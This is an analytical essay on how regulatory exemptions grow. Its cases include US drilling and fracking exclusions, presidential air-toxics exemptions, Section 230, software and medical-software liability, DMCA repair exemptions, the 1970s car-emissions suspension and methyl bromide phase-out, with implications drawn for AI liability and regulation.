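When EPA first drafted rules under the 1976 hazardous-waste law, it proposed to treat drilling waste separately because there was an enormous amount of it and it seemed less toxic than typical factory waste. In 1980 Congress went further and excluded the salty water that comes up with oil and gas, drilling fluids, and related wastes until EPA had studied them, which was supposed to take two years. Even if EPA then decided to regulate them as hazardous, its rules would take effect only if Congress passed another law approving them.

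EPA finished the study in 1987, five years late. It found harmful substances such as benzene in some of the waste and described dozens of cases of damage, many of which involved violations of state rules. In 1988 it nevertheless decided against hazardous-waste regulation because it considered state programmes generally adequate and full regulation very expensive. That judgement was defensible and based on evidence, but it left in place the two-year exclusion, which has now lasted 46 years. EPA had also promised to fill gaps in state regulation with lighter federal rules, but in 2019, after environmental groups had taken it to court, it concluded that no new rules were necessary.

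The exclusion has grown much more in duration than in the volume of waste it covers. American wells produced about 21 billion barrels of waste water in 1985 and about 24 billion in 2017. Oddly, the exclusion depends on where the waste comes from, so sludge from a well can escape rules that would apply to equally toxic sludge from a factory.

The exclusion for hydraulic fracturing grew because the technique spread after Congress exempted it. Companies fracture rock by pumping fluid underground at high pressure to release oil or gas. Federal drinking-water law requires permits for many kinds of underground injection, but EPA had assumed that fracturing was not covered. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that the law did cover it, in a case about methane from coal seams in Alabama.

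EPA responded with a study of fracturing in coal seams and concluded in 2004 that the practice posed little or no threat to drinking water. The study relied on published work, interviews and reported incidents, and EPA did not test water wells itself. Weston Wilson, an EPA engineer, told Congress that the conclusion was scientifically unsound and that most of the expert reviewers had conflicts of interest. In 2005 Congress excluded fracturing from the permit requirement, except where companies used diesel fuel.

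The study concerned coal seams, but the exclusion covered fracturing in all kinds of rock, including shale, where fracturing expanded most. The US had about 23,000 fractured wells in 2000 and about 300,000 in 2015, when they supplied two-thirds of its natural gas. Shale usually lies deeper than drinking water, so cracking the rock may be safer there than in a shallow coal seam. But shale wells use far more fluid, and a leaking well or a surface spill can pollute water however deep the shale is.

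EPA concluded in 2016 that fracturing and related activities can harm drinking water in some circumstances, but it had too little data to estimate how often this happens nationally. Elaine Hill and Lala Ma later found that shale wells near public water sources in Pennsylvania worsened both water quality and newborns' health. Their study measures the effect of drilling, not of the exclusion, and states also regulate wells, so it is unclear how much of this harm federal permits would have prevented. EPA can still act if a well may endanger people's health, but it has to build its case without the information a permit system would have collected.

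### Presidential exemptions since 2025

The power plant, chemical and drilling exemptions covered whole categories, so no company had to apply. Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act works more like a waiver. It lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years if the technology to meet the limit is not available and the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president used this power in the 55 years after Congress created it, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*. NRDC, an environmental group, is suing over the exemptions, so its account is partisan, though the government does not appear to dispute this claim.

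In March 2025 EPA invited companies to request exemptions from nine rules issued in 2024, which it was also planning to reconsider. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Invites Regulated Industries to Apply for Exemption from Hazardous Air Pollutant* dates the web page with the invitation to 24 March, a week before requests were due. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* (2025) required companies to email the name of the plant, the standard and the length of time they wanted, and to explain why the technology was not available and why national security required an extension. EPA also told them not to include proprietary information, although a plant's engineering plans and costs may be the best evidence of whether it can comply.

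Grist reports that hundreds of companies wrote in. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained at least 3,000 pages of the emails. The owner of a Pennsylvania plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin wrote that keeping its compliance costs low was important for US security. It received an exemption 11 days later. Freeport-McMoRan, which runs a copper smelter in Arizona, argued that the new rule would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reduce emissions very little. Formosa Plastics wanted more time to design and install equipment at a plant in Louisiana, and said its plastic was important for products such as blood bags.

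Some of these may be good reasons to change a rule or delay its start, but they do not obviously show that the technology was unavailable, which is the legal test. If a company needs two years to install a device, for example, the device is presumably available.

The president's seven proclamations in 2025 exempted about 180 plants in six industries. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) puts the total at 202 plants in 39 states and Puerto Rico by October 2026. The table combines industry shares from NRDC with counts from ProPublica and from a lawsuit that the legal group Earthjustice published.

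| Industry | Share that received exemptions |
|---|---|
| Coal power plants | About a third (71 plants) |
| Chemical plants under the 2024 rule | Nearly a quarter (50 plants) |
| Commercial sterilisers, mainly of medical devices | Nearly half |
| Main copper smelters | One of two |
| Processing of taconite, a low-grade iron ore | All |
| Coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking | All (11 plants) |

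ProPublica found few signs that the administration had refused exemptions. It rejected a blanket request that two trade groups made for about 640 companies, but only because each company had to apply for itself. The administration has not announced decisions for makers of tyres, steel and lime, who were also on EPA's list.

Probably no one examined the claims closely. EPA says it forwarded the emails to the White House and played no part in the decisions. One proclamation listed a Louisiana plant as being in Alabama and exempted another plant that may not exist. According to NRDC, the proclamation for sterilisers, which was supposed to protect the supply of sterile medical equipment, included a site that treats spices and nuts.

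The White House answers that the 2024 rules demanded technologies that "don't exist outside the imagination of Biden's EPA bureaucrats", and that critical industries might have had to shut down. In *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security*, the president argued that defence, medicine and semiconductor production depend on American chemicals. A country could have good reason to keep a polluting factory open if it were the only source of something hospitals need, but that depends on the particular factory and product. Lipton and Joselow, who reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents, found little detail behind the industry's security claims and found that the necessary equipment was readily available. ProPublica reports that several utilities had publicly said they were already installing controls to meet the new limits.

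Environmental and community groups have sued five times. Four of the cases are now before a federal court in Washington. The first dates from October 2025 and concerns chemical plants, and the other three concern coke ovens, taconite and sterilisers. In March 2026 a judge joined the four to settle their common legal questions. The court had not decided the cases when ProPublica published its investigation that spring.

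The plaintiffs argue that the president misread "not available". NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* points out that many of the duties on chemical plants are better working practices, such as checking for leaks more often and not postponing repairs. Several exempted sterilisers already have the equipment they need, according to the complaint described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Medical Sterilizer Plant Emission Exemption Draws Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs in the coke-oven case call the exemptions a pretext for suspending the rules while EPA rewrites them. Congress lets EPA itself suspend a rule for only three months while rewriting it.

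The government's main answer is that courts may not review the exemptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) says that the law requires only that the president "determines" that the two conditions hold. The president does not have to name the missing technology, keep a record of the evidence or consider plants one at a time, and "any" plant can mean every plant in an industry. The memorandum also says that Congress can supervise the exemptions, since the president has to report each one to it. If courts can review them, it argues, the plaintiffs' burden is "insurmountable", because they would have to show a brazen violation of an unambiguous law.

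The argument from the word "determines" is serious, and the government may win with it. But that would be a strange way to assign the burden of proof, because neighbours who object would have to prove far more than the companies, which had to give reasons to a president who did not have to test them. In April 2026 two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff, introduced a bill that would require Congress to consent to each exemption.

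It is too early to measure the exemptions' effect on health. EPA had expected the chemical-plant rule to prevent more than 6,200 tons of toxic pollution a year. If the exempted quarter of plants is typical, a two-year exemption would allow roughly 3,100 extra tons. NRDC blames the exemptions for a surge in pollution from coal plants in 2025, but this is doubtful because ProPublica reports that the rules were not due to take effect until 2026 and 2027. In April 2026, an exempted steriliser near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The leak shows why neighbours want monitoring at the plant's boundary, but the new rules also did not require that until 2027.

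ProPublica points out that the two-year exemptions for coal plants have in effect become permanent. In February 2026 the administration repealed the stricter limits, so the 71 exempted plants will not have to meet them when their exemptions expire. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) reports that the administration is also rewriting the rule for chemical plants. Elsewhere, EPA's instructions allow extensions of up to two more years, which companies can renew.

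## How did exemptions for software grow?

Software companies have rarely had to request exemptions, whereas the companies that wanted relief from pollution limits had to send an email. Congress gave online services immunity from many lawsuits and excluded much medical software from the definition of a medical device, while software makers protected themselves with licence terms that customers accept without reading. Because companies don't have to apply for these protections, nobody keeps a list of who uses them. Copyright law is the main exception, because people who want to break a digital lock have to ask for permission and support their request with evidence.

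### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's posts because it removed offensive messages and so acted like a publisher. A rival that screened nothing had escaped liability four years earlier, so the safest policy was apparently not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The purposes listed in the official text on GovInfo include removing "disincentives" to develop filters that parents could use to restrict what children see. *Section 230* (2023), by EFF, a digital rights group that supports the law, gives the broader reason that users can speak freely only if the law protects the services that carry their speech, from email to Wikipedia.

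Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. American law had long held distributors, such as bookshops, liable for a libel only if they knew about it, and Section 230 does not mention distributors. Kenneth Zeran relied on this gap when he sued AOL. Somebody had posted advertisements there for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's phone number. He received death threats and complained to AOL, but more posts appeared. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaints, because services that could be sued for ignoring complaints would delete whatever anyone objected to. That fear was reasonable, but the ruling also left services with little legal reason to act on a complaint. By 2019 another appeals court had applied the immunity to claims about the design of the dating app Grindr. The man who sued had a former boyfriend who used fake profiles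 to send hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace.

A company that relies on Section 230 formally carries the burden of showing that it applies. According to doc.surf's *Section 230*, courts generally require the defendant to show that it provides or uses an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. But judges can often decide this from the complaint alone, and the case then ends before the plaintiff can demand the company's internal records. A proposal from the Office of Senator Warner would require the provider to prove its defence by a preponderance of the evidence, and would remove the immunity where the provider had accepted payment to carry the speech. The change in the burden would matter mostly because more cases would reach the stage where companies must produce evidence.

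Section 230 never covered federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress also removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Courts have limited it too. In 2008 a court let a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com proceed because the site had helped create the disputed content by making users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. In 2021 another court let the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because they objected to Snap's own design rather than to anything a user had posted. Appeals courts now disagree about recommendation algorithms. One held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old were the company's own speech, and another held in 2025 that Facebook's recommendations were part of ordinary publishing.

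Courts also have not settled whether Section 230 covers text written by an AI model. The immunity applies only to information from "another" provider, and the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as its provider. A chatbot's operator seems to fit that description when the chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person. The operator could answer that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. That argument is convincing when the chatbot quotes a source but much less so when it composes a new sentence. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output might fall outside the law's protection, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. The law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect such output. AI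 developers therefore have good reason to seek a separate liability shield.

### Licence terms and product liability

Someone injured by a defective toaster can usually sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Customers have had much less success suing over defective software. In 1993 a construction company, M.A. Mortenson, prepared a bid with software from Timberline, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but its licence limited any claim to the price of the software, and Washington State's supreme court enforced that limit in 2000.

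A licence binds only the customer, so it doesn't protect a company against an injured stranger, but two legal doctrines often did. American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence or a defective product, and bad software usually causes losses of that kind. Courts also tended to reserve strict product liability for physical things and to treat software as a service or as information. An influential 1991 case concerned two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book about mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it remarked in passing that software might be one. These doctrines gave little protection to the maker of a car whose software disabled the brakes, because the car was plainly a product. They are also weakening. In 2025 a federal judge allowed a suit over a teenager's suicide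 to proceed on the claim that the chatbot app Character.AI was a defectively designed product.

The European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable, even when it is not at fault, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of private data, and it cannot escape this liability through a contract. The directive protects only individuals, so a European company in Mortenson's position would still have to bear the cost of its mistaken bid.

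The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Suppose an AI system lets a home boiler overheat, and the boiler burns a resident. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose its records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If it complies but the system is too complex for her to prove exactly what went wrong, she only has to show that a defect was likely for the court to presume one. The same applies to the causal link. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The lower standard of proof will probably help most in countries such as Germany, where civil courts normally require near certainty.

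A company that wants one of the directive's exemptions must prove that it qualifies. For example, it can show that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It generally cannot avoid liability on the grounds that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

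Under the directive, courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that is exempt from the requirement cannot break it, so the injured person cannot rely on that presumption. When the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, it therefore also postponed one way for victims to prove their case.

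The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, whereas the AI Act's open-source relief depends largely on what the developer publishes. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that products already on the market also stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. This condition could lead to the same disputes over updates as the AI Act's exemption for existing systems.

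### Medical software

Medical software can count as a medical device in the United States, and riskier devices need FDA permission before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Some were fairly uncontroversial, such as billing programs and apps that encourage exercise. The difficult category was software that helps doctors and nurses decide on a diagnosis or treatment.

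Such software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, such as X-rays, or signals from diagnostic devices (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information such as patient records and published guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. A program that compares a patient's records with treatment guidelines and displays the relevant passages could qualify. CITI Program, a training provider, notes that software for patients and their carers generally remains a device.

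Congress thought the exclusion was safe because the last condition lets doctors check a program's reasoning and catch its mistakes. That is sensible if doctors do check, but a busy doctor may simply trust a program that has been right many times before. An AI model can also produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Companies judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions. Because the exclusion is part of the definition of a device, FDA would probably have to prove that a product falls outside it, under the reasoning in *Meacham*. Congress did let FDA bring decision software back under regulation, but the burden of justification is on the agency, as it is with dietary supplements. FDA must find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order and invite comments.

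FDA has changed which software counts as a device mainly through guidance. In 2022 it said that software offering a single recommendation rather than a list of options generally remained a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA was adding conditions Congress had not enacted.

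In January 2026 FDA replaced that guidance. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* adds that FDA will do the same for certain prediction software and will leave some non-invasive wearable monitors unregulated. FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that neither revised document specifically mentions AI, and that FDA unusually made these substantial changes without asking for public comment.

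The critics may have been right that the 2022 guidance misread the statute, but easing enforcement is a poor way to correct that mistake, because the software is still legally a device and FDA merely chooses not to apply the rules. The guidance is also not legally binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes, so a later commissioner could change course without new legislation, and companies cannot be sure how long the relief will last. No company had to show that its own product was safe enough to receive it.

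### Breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, even for a purpose that copyright law otherwise allows. It protects copyright rather than safety, but its exemptions are the longest-running test of making claimants justify exemptions for software. The law has spread well beyond films and music. Regan Smith, then the Copyright Office's general counsel, told the Senate that locks on software in consumer devices had connected the law to activities such as repairing tractors.

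Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides on temporary exemptions after advice from the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Claimants must define the works and uses they want to exempt and show that the ban will more likely than not interfere with lawful uses during the next three years. The 2024 rule in the Federal Register sets out this standard. Jonathan Band, a copyright lawyer, counted the exempted classes and the words describing them up to 2021. The last row comes from the rule now in force, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*.

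| Round | Exempted classes | Words in the exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 | 35 |
| 2003 | 4 | 239 |
| 2006 | 6 | 567 |
| 2010 | 6 | 961 |
| 2012 | 5 | 1,172 |
| 2015 | 10 | 2,290 |
| 2018 | 14 | 2,494 |
| 2021 | 21 | 4,308 |
| 2024 | 22 | Not in Band's count |

The number of exemptions depends on how one counts, because some classes contain several. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) puts it at "over two dozen". Either way, the list has grown about elevenfold since 2000. Their text has grown much faster, which Band attributes to the Office trying to satisfy both sides by adding conditions. For instance, a university researcher who wants to analyse a collection of films by computer must meet requirements on who owns the copies, who may see them and how the university secures them.

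The exemptions have stayed close to what the evidence supports. In 2024 two groups asked for permission to repair all commercial and industrial equipment and offered four examples. The Register found enough evidence only for equipment that prepares food in shops and restaurants, so the exemption covers ice-cream machines but not factory robots. Exemptions can also be less useful than they look, because the Librarian can allow an owner to break a lock but cannot allow anyone to sell the tools for doing it. Several exemptions also include a warning that they give no protection under other laws, such as those against hacking.

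### A simpler way to renew

At first, claimants had to start again in every round. The Library of Congress' *Statement of the Librarian of Congress Relating to Section 1201 Rulemaking* said in 2003 that exemptions would expire "unless proponents prove their case once again". The law professor Blake Reid told the Senate that advocates for blind readers, who wanted software to read e-books aloud, had to return six more times after their first success. AAU (2016), which represents research universities, asked for a presumption in favour of existing exemptions, which opponents would have to rebut.

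The U.S. Copyright Office introduced something close to this for the 2018 round. Under the current procedure, described in the Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), a claimant writes a paragraph or two on why people still need the exemption and declares that, to the best of its knowledge, the relevant facts and law have not materially changed. Opponents then have to produce evidence, rather than speculation, of new developments such as a court ruling or a new business model. If they succeed, the claimant has to prove its case in full again. Renewal therefore shifts a burden of production to the opponents and leaves the burden of persuasion with the claimant.

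The latest round used both parts of this procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that it received 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend all but one of the existing exemptions. The remaining exemption lets hospitals and independent technicians break locks to repair medical devices. An appeals court upheld it in September 2026 (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA*, 2026). But manufacturers offered sworn evidence that they sell their servicing software and manuals separately from the software that runs a device, according to an article in an investment newsletter (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026). Despite the court ruling, the repairers therefore face a new hearing and have until 7 December to submit their evidence. The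 present exemption lasts until October 2027.

### Is growth a failure?

Band attributes much of the elevenfold increase to the spread of digital locks, which made the ban interfere with more and more lawful activities. The increase need not mean that the burden of proof failed. If the ban's reach grows and each new exemption answers a proven problem, lawmakers should have wanted a longer list. Band adds that copyright owners repeatedly predicted disasters that never happened. He writes as a critic of the process, but the Office's willingness to renew almost every exemption suggests that they have done little obvious damage.

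There is better evidence that the process turns away good requests. In 2021 the Librarian let disabled players use other controllers with their video games. Nobody applied to renew this exemption in 2024, so it lapsed, although the Office had found the case for it strong and urged Congress to make it permanent. *Unbalanced Interests* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a sports streaming company whose request failed in 2021 after it filed a petition but missed the later round of comments. The Office can investigate on its own but generally relies on claimants for evidence.

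Weinberg also counts 96 participants in the 2024 round, who filed over 1,000 pages. Most had no direct financial interest in the outcome. He found only 12 lawsuits from the three years before that round ended that had a meaningful connection to the ban, and all 12 also included ordinary copyright claims. He concludes that the process takes far more effort than enforcing the ban and that Congress should consider abolishing it. Lawsuits are an incomplete measure, since a ban can deter people without anyone suing them, but a law that needs 22 exceptions for lawful behaviour probably forbids too much.

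The 2024 round also included a request for permission to get around safeguards on AI systems while researching biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption, and academics told the Office that fear of Section 1201 was discouraging their work. The Register agreed that the research was important but recommended refusal, because the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from copyright law would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

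## Why do some exemptions spread while others stay narrow?

An exemption can grow in several ways. More parties may use it, as when the number of dietary supplements on sale rose from about 4,000 to more than 100,000. It may cover more activities, as when a study of coal seams led to an exclusion for fracturing in every kind of rock. It may last longer than planned, like the exclusion for drilling waste, which was meant to last two years and is now 46 years old. Claimants may also need less proof, as they now do to renew permission to break a digital lock. It helps to measure these changes separately because they can move in opposite directions. For example, the list of digital-lock exemptions became longer while their conditions became stricter.

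An exemption that grows may still be a good one. For example, exemptions for breaking digital locks grew as the locks spread to devices that people needed to repair. Growth should also be compared with the size of the regulated activity. If an industry doubles in size and twice as many companies use an exemption, the exemption has not really spread.

### What makes exemptions spread

Suppose exempting a factory from installing a filter saves its owner $2 million a year and costs each of a million neighbours $3 in extra illness. The neighbours lose more in total, but none of them will spend a day at a hearing over $3, while the owner will gladly hire a lawyer. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this imbalance in 1965, and his account fits the compounding pharmacies' successful campaign in Congress.

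Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) argue in *Unrules* that American law makes the imbalance worse. They use the word "unrules" for decisions that lift or limit a duty. An agency must meet requirements for openness, cost-benefit analysis and judicial review when it imposes a duty, and these requirements are generally weaker when it lifts one. But concentrated gains can't fully explain why some exemptions spread and others don't, because nearly every safety rule costs a few companies a lot and benefits many people a little. Whether an exemption spreads also depends on whether anyone with money at stake wants it refused.

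Companies can also change what they do in order to qualify. Boeing certified the first 737 MAX as an amended version of an older aircraft, which typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type. American medical-device companies can avoid the full review by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that only 1% of devices went through the full review, and quote a former head of the FDA who called the exception "a little loophole" that became the rule. Many devices are too simple to need a full review, so the 1% doesn't prove abuse. Still, a company can compare each new device with the previous one until the latest has little in common with the first. The early drafts of SB 1047 would have let AI developers build similar chains.

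Renewal by default makes exemptions last, because opponents have to find the time, votes and evidence to end them. A sunset clause is supposed to shift that work to the exemption's supporters. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), which studied these clauses in emergency laws, warns that they often fail to stop such measures from continuing. They may also make laws easier to pass. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* found that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses pass significantly more often than government bills in general, and that governments use the clauses to overcome objections and avoid scrutiny. Some of those bills were probably urgent and would have passed anyway. But a legislature that readily grants "temporary" exemptions and then renews them could end up with more exemptions than one that never used sunset clauses.

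A regulator may also grant exemptions because it has too few staff to refuse them. Suppose an official needs one day to approve a request and ten days to write a refusal that will hold up in court. With 100 requests and 200 working days, she can refuse only 11, however many deserve it. The histories offer only indirect evidence for this, mostly cases in which agencies exempted things to save effort. In 1973 EPA exempted certain ship discharges, including ballast water, from permit requirements because, as an official later put it, "we thought that was not an important area to deal with". Over the following decades, ships brought zebra mussels into the Great Lakes, where they clog drainage pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year.

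Finally, an exemption for one company gives its rivals a reason to ask for the same. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* summarises advice that supports such requests: American agencies should treat parties equally unless there are extenuating circumstances. National Affairs' *Government by Waiver* argues that companies which depend on officials for individual favours can hardly oppose abuses of power. On that view, a wide exemption with clear conditions may be better than a few discretionary ones.

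In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit had to choose between exempting one company and exempting its competitors too. International Harvester wanted its light trucks and similar vehicles excused from strict emission limits for 1975 models. The court refused to exempt Harvester alone because other companies' light trucks couldn't meet the limits either, and Harvester would have gained an advantage over any competitor that complied. Instead, it interpreted the limits as covering only passenger cars, which left every company's light trucks under looser standards.

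### One more year for the carmakers

The main dispute in the case was about cars. In 1970 Congress required 1975 models to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. No available technology could achieve this. In *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, Johnson (2016) calls the law "technology-forcing", meaning that Congress set the result and left companies to invent the means.

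Congress also allowed a single one-year suspension. EPA could grant it only if the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, and a National Academy of Sciences study and other information had not indicated otherwise. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest or public health and welfare, and the carmakers had to have made all good-faith efforts. EPA had to decide within 60 days. Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in the spring of 1972. EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all, and the four American companies sued.

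The court agreed that the companies had to provide data, since they had tested the cars. EPA had test results from about 500 vehicles, including some results it had subpoenaed from other carmakers and from makers of catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Only one car had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits applied. EPA answered that it could predict from these results that the companies would meet the limits by 1975.

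The court then shifted part of the burden to EPA, because EPA had devised the prediction method and understood it best. EPA had to give reasons to think the method was reliable, and it had not. Its calculations assumed that the emissions of Ford's car would improve with age, while the National Academy had expected them to get much worse. Its prediction for General Motors was for a hypothetical car that combined that company's engine with converter results obtained mainly on Fords. In the terms used earlier, the companies kept the burden of persuasion at the ordinary standard, and EPA acquired a burden of production once it relied on a forecast to outweigh actual tests.

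The court chose this arrangement partly by comparing the harm each kind of error would do. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a wrong refusal later by relaxing the limits, but could do little about a wrong suspension. The usual argument for refusing AI waivers is much the same. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would punish the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead, and if EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute, Ford would already have tooled up to make cars that cost more and performed worse than its rivals'. The National Academy also expected a one-year suspension to add little pollution. A careful AI developer could be punished in the same way if it paid for a long test and the regulator then excused everyone who hadn't started.

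The court did not grant the suspension, because EPA had yet to decide on good faith and the public interest. EPA held new hearings and granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973, but set interim limits. According to the reasoning reproduced in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), Ruckelshaus feared shortages and defects if every company fitted converters to every car at once. He therefore set limits that would require converters on all new passenger cars in California, about a tenth of the national market.

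| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls (typical emissions) | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 models, nationwide | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 models, as Congress intended | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 1975 models, interim limit nationwide | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 models, interim limit in California | 0.9 | 9 |

The exemption therefore still halved the permitted pollution, but it lasted longer than one year. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, recounts the delays that followed. In 1974 Congress kept the interim limits for another model year. In 1975 EPA granted a further delay over fears that converters would emit dangerous sulphates, a danger that never materialised. In 1977 Congress postponed the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and loosened the planned limit on nitrogen oxides. The one-year suspension had become a five-year delay for hydrocarbons,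 though the limits in force never returned to their earlier, looser levels.

The technology was ready before the limits took effect. General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75% and Ford to 70%, although the EPA had thought most models outside California would not need them. In 1976 Volvo, the first company to ask for the suspension, presented a car that beat the original limits, including the nitrogen oxide limit, and used less fuel than its dirtier models. Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970 and attributes much of the improvement to the converter.

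Competition helped contain the exemption here. A company that has already paid for compliance has good reason to oppose an exemption for its rivals. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, but General Motors, which by one estimate had spent $215 million on converters, testified that they were ready and would save fuel. Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Converter manufacturers also had a commercial reason to contradict the carmakers. One of them, Engelhard, told EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier for doing so, which Chrysler denied.

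The hearings also gave EPA information it could not easily have obtained otherwise. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that a legal settlement had forbidden the carmakers to share research on emission controls since 1969. Outsiders knew little about the results each company had reached on its own. Because the companies had to prove that the technology was unavailable, they had to show how far their research had progressed.

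### Methyl bromide, tonne by tonne

Farmers used methyl bromide gas to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for uses that the treaty's members approved as critical.

A country had to nominate each use and the amount it wanted. It had to show that no alternative was technically and economically feasible and that existing stocks would not suffice. A committee of technical experts checked the nomination, could ask for more information, and recommended all of the amount, part of it or none. If the country still gave too little information, the treaty's procedures required the committee to record that it was "unable to assess" the request. The members then voted on an amount for a particular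 year, after which the ban applied again. Countries also had to report their use and file a plan for ending it. The American part of the process alone took up to three years per round, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

The table adds up the figures for developed and developing countries in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by TEAP, the treaty's technical panel.

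| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Of which United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 377 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 | 0 |
| 2019 | 147 | 117 | 0 |
| 2021 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

The small rise in 2015 came from developing countries, whose own deadline had just passed. By 2025 nominations had fallen from more than 140 to one, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol approved it and recorded Canada's commitment not to ask again for 2026. *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports that Canada then cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting.

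Most of this decline came from countries asking for less, rather than from members refusing requests. In every year shown before 2025, the members approved between 78% and 86% of what countries requested. If each country had asked every year for exactly what it got the year before, and the members had always cut 15%, requests would still have been about 5,100 tonnes in 2013, rather than the actual 741. The need to justify every tonne again probably encouraged countries to ask for less, but so did better alternatives and a fixed expectation that the exemptions would end.

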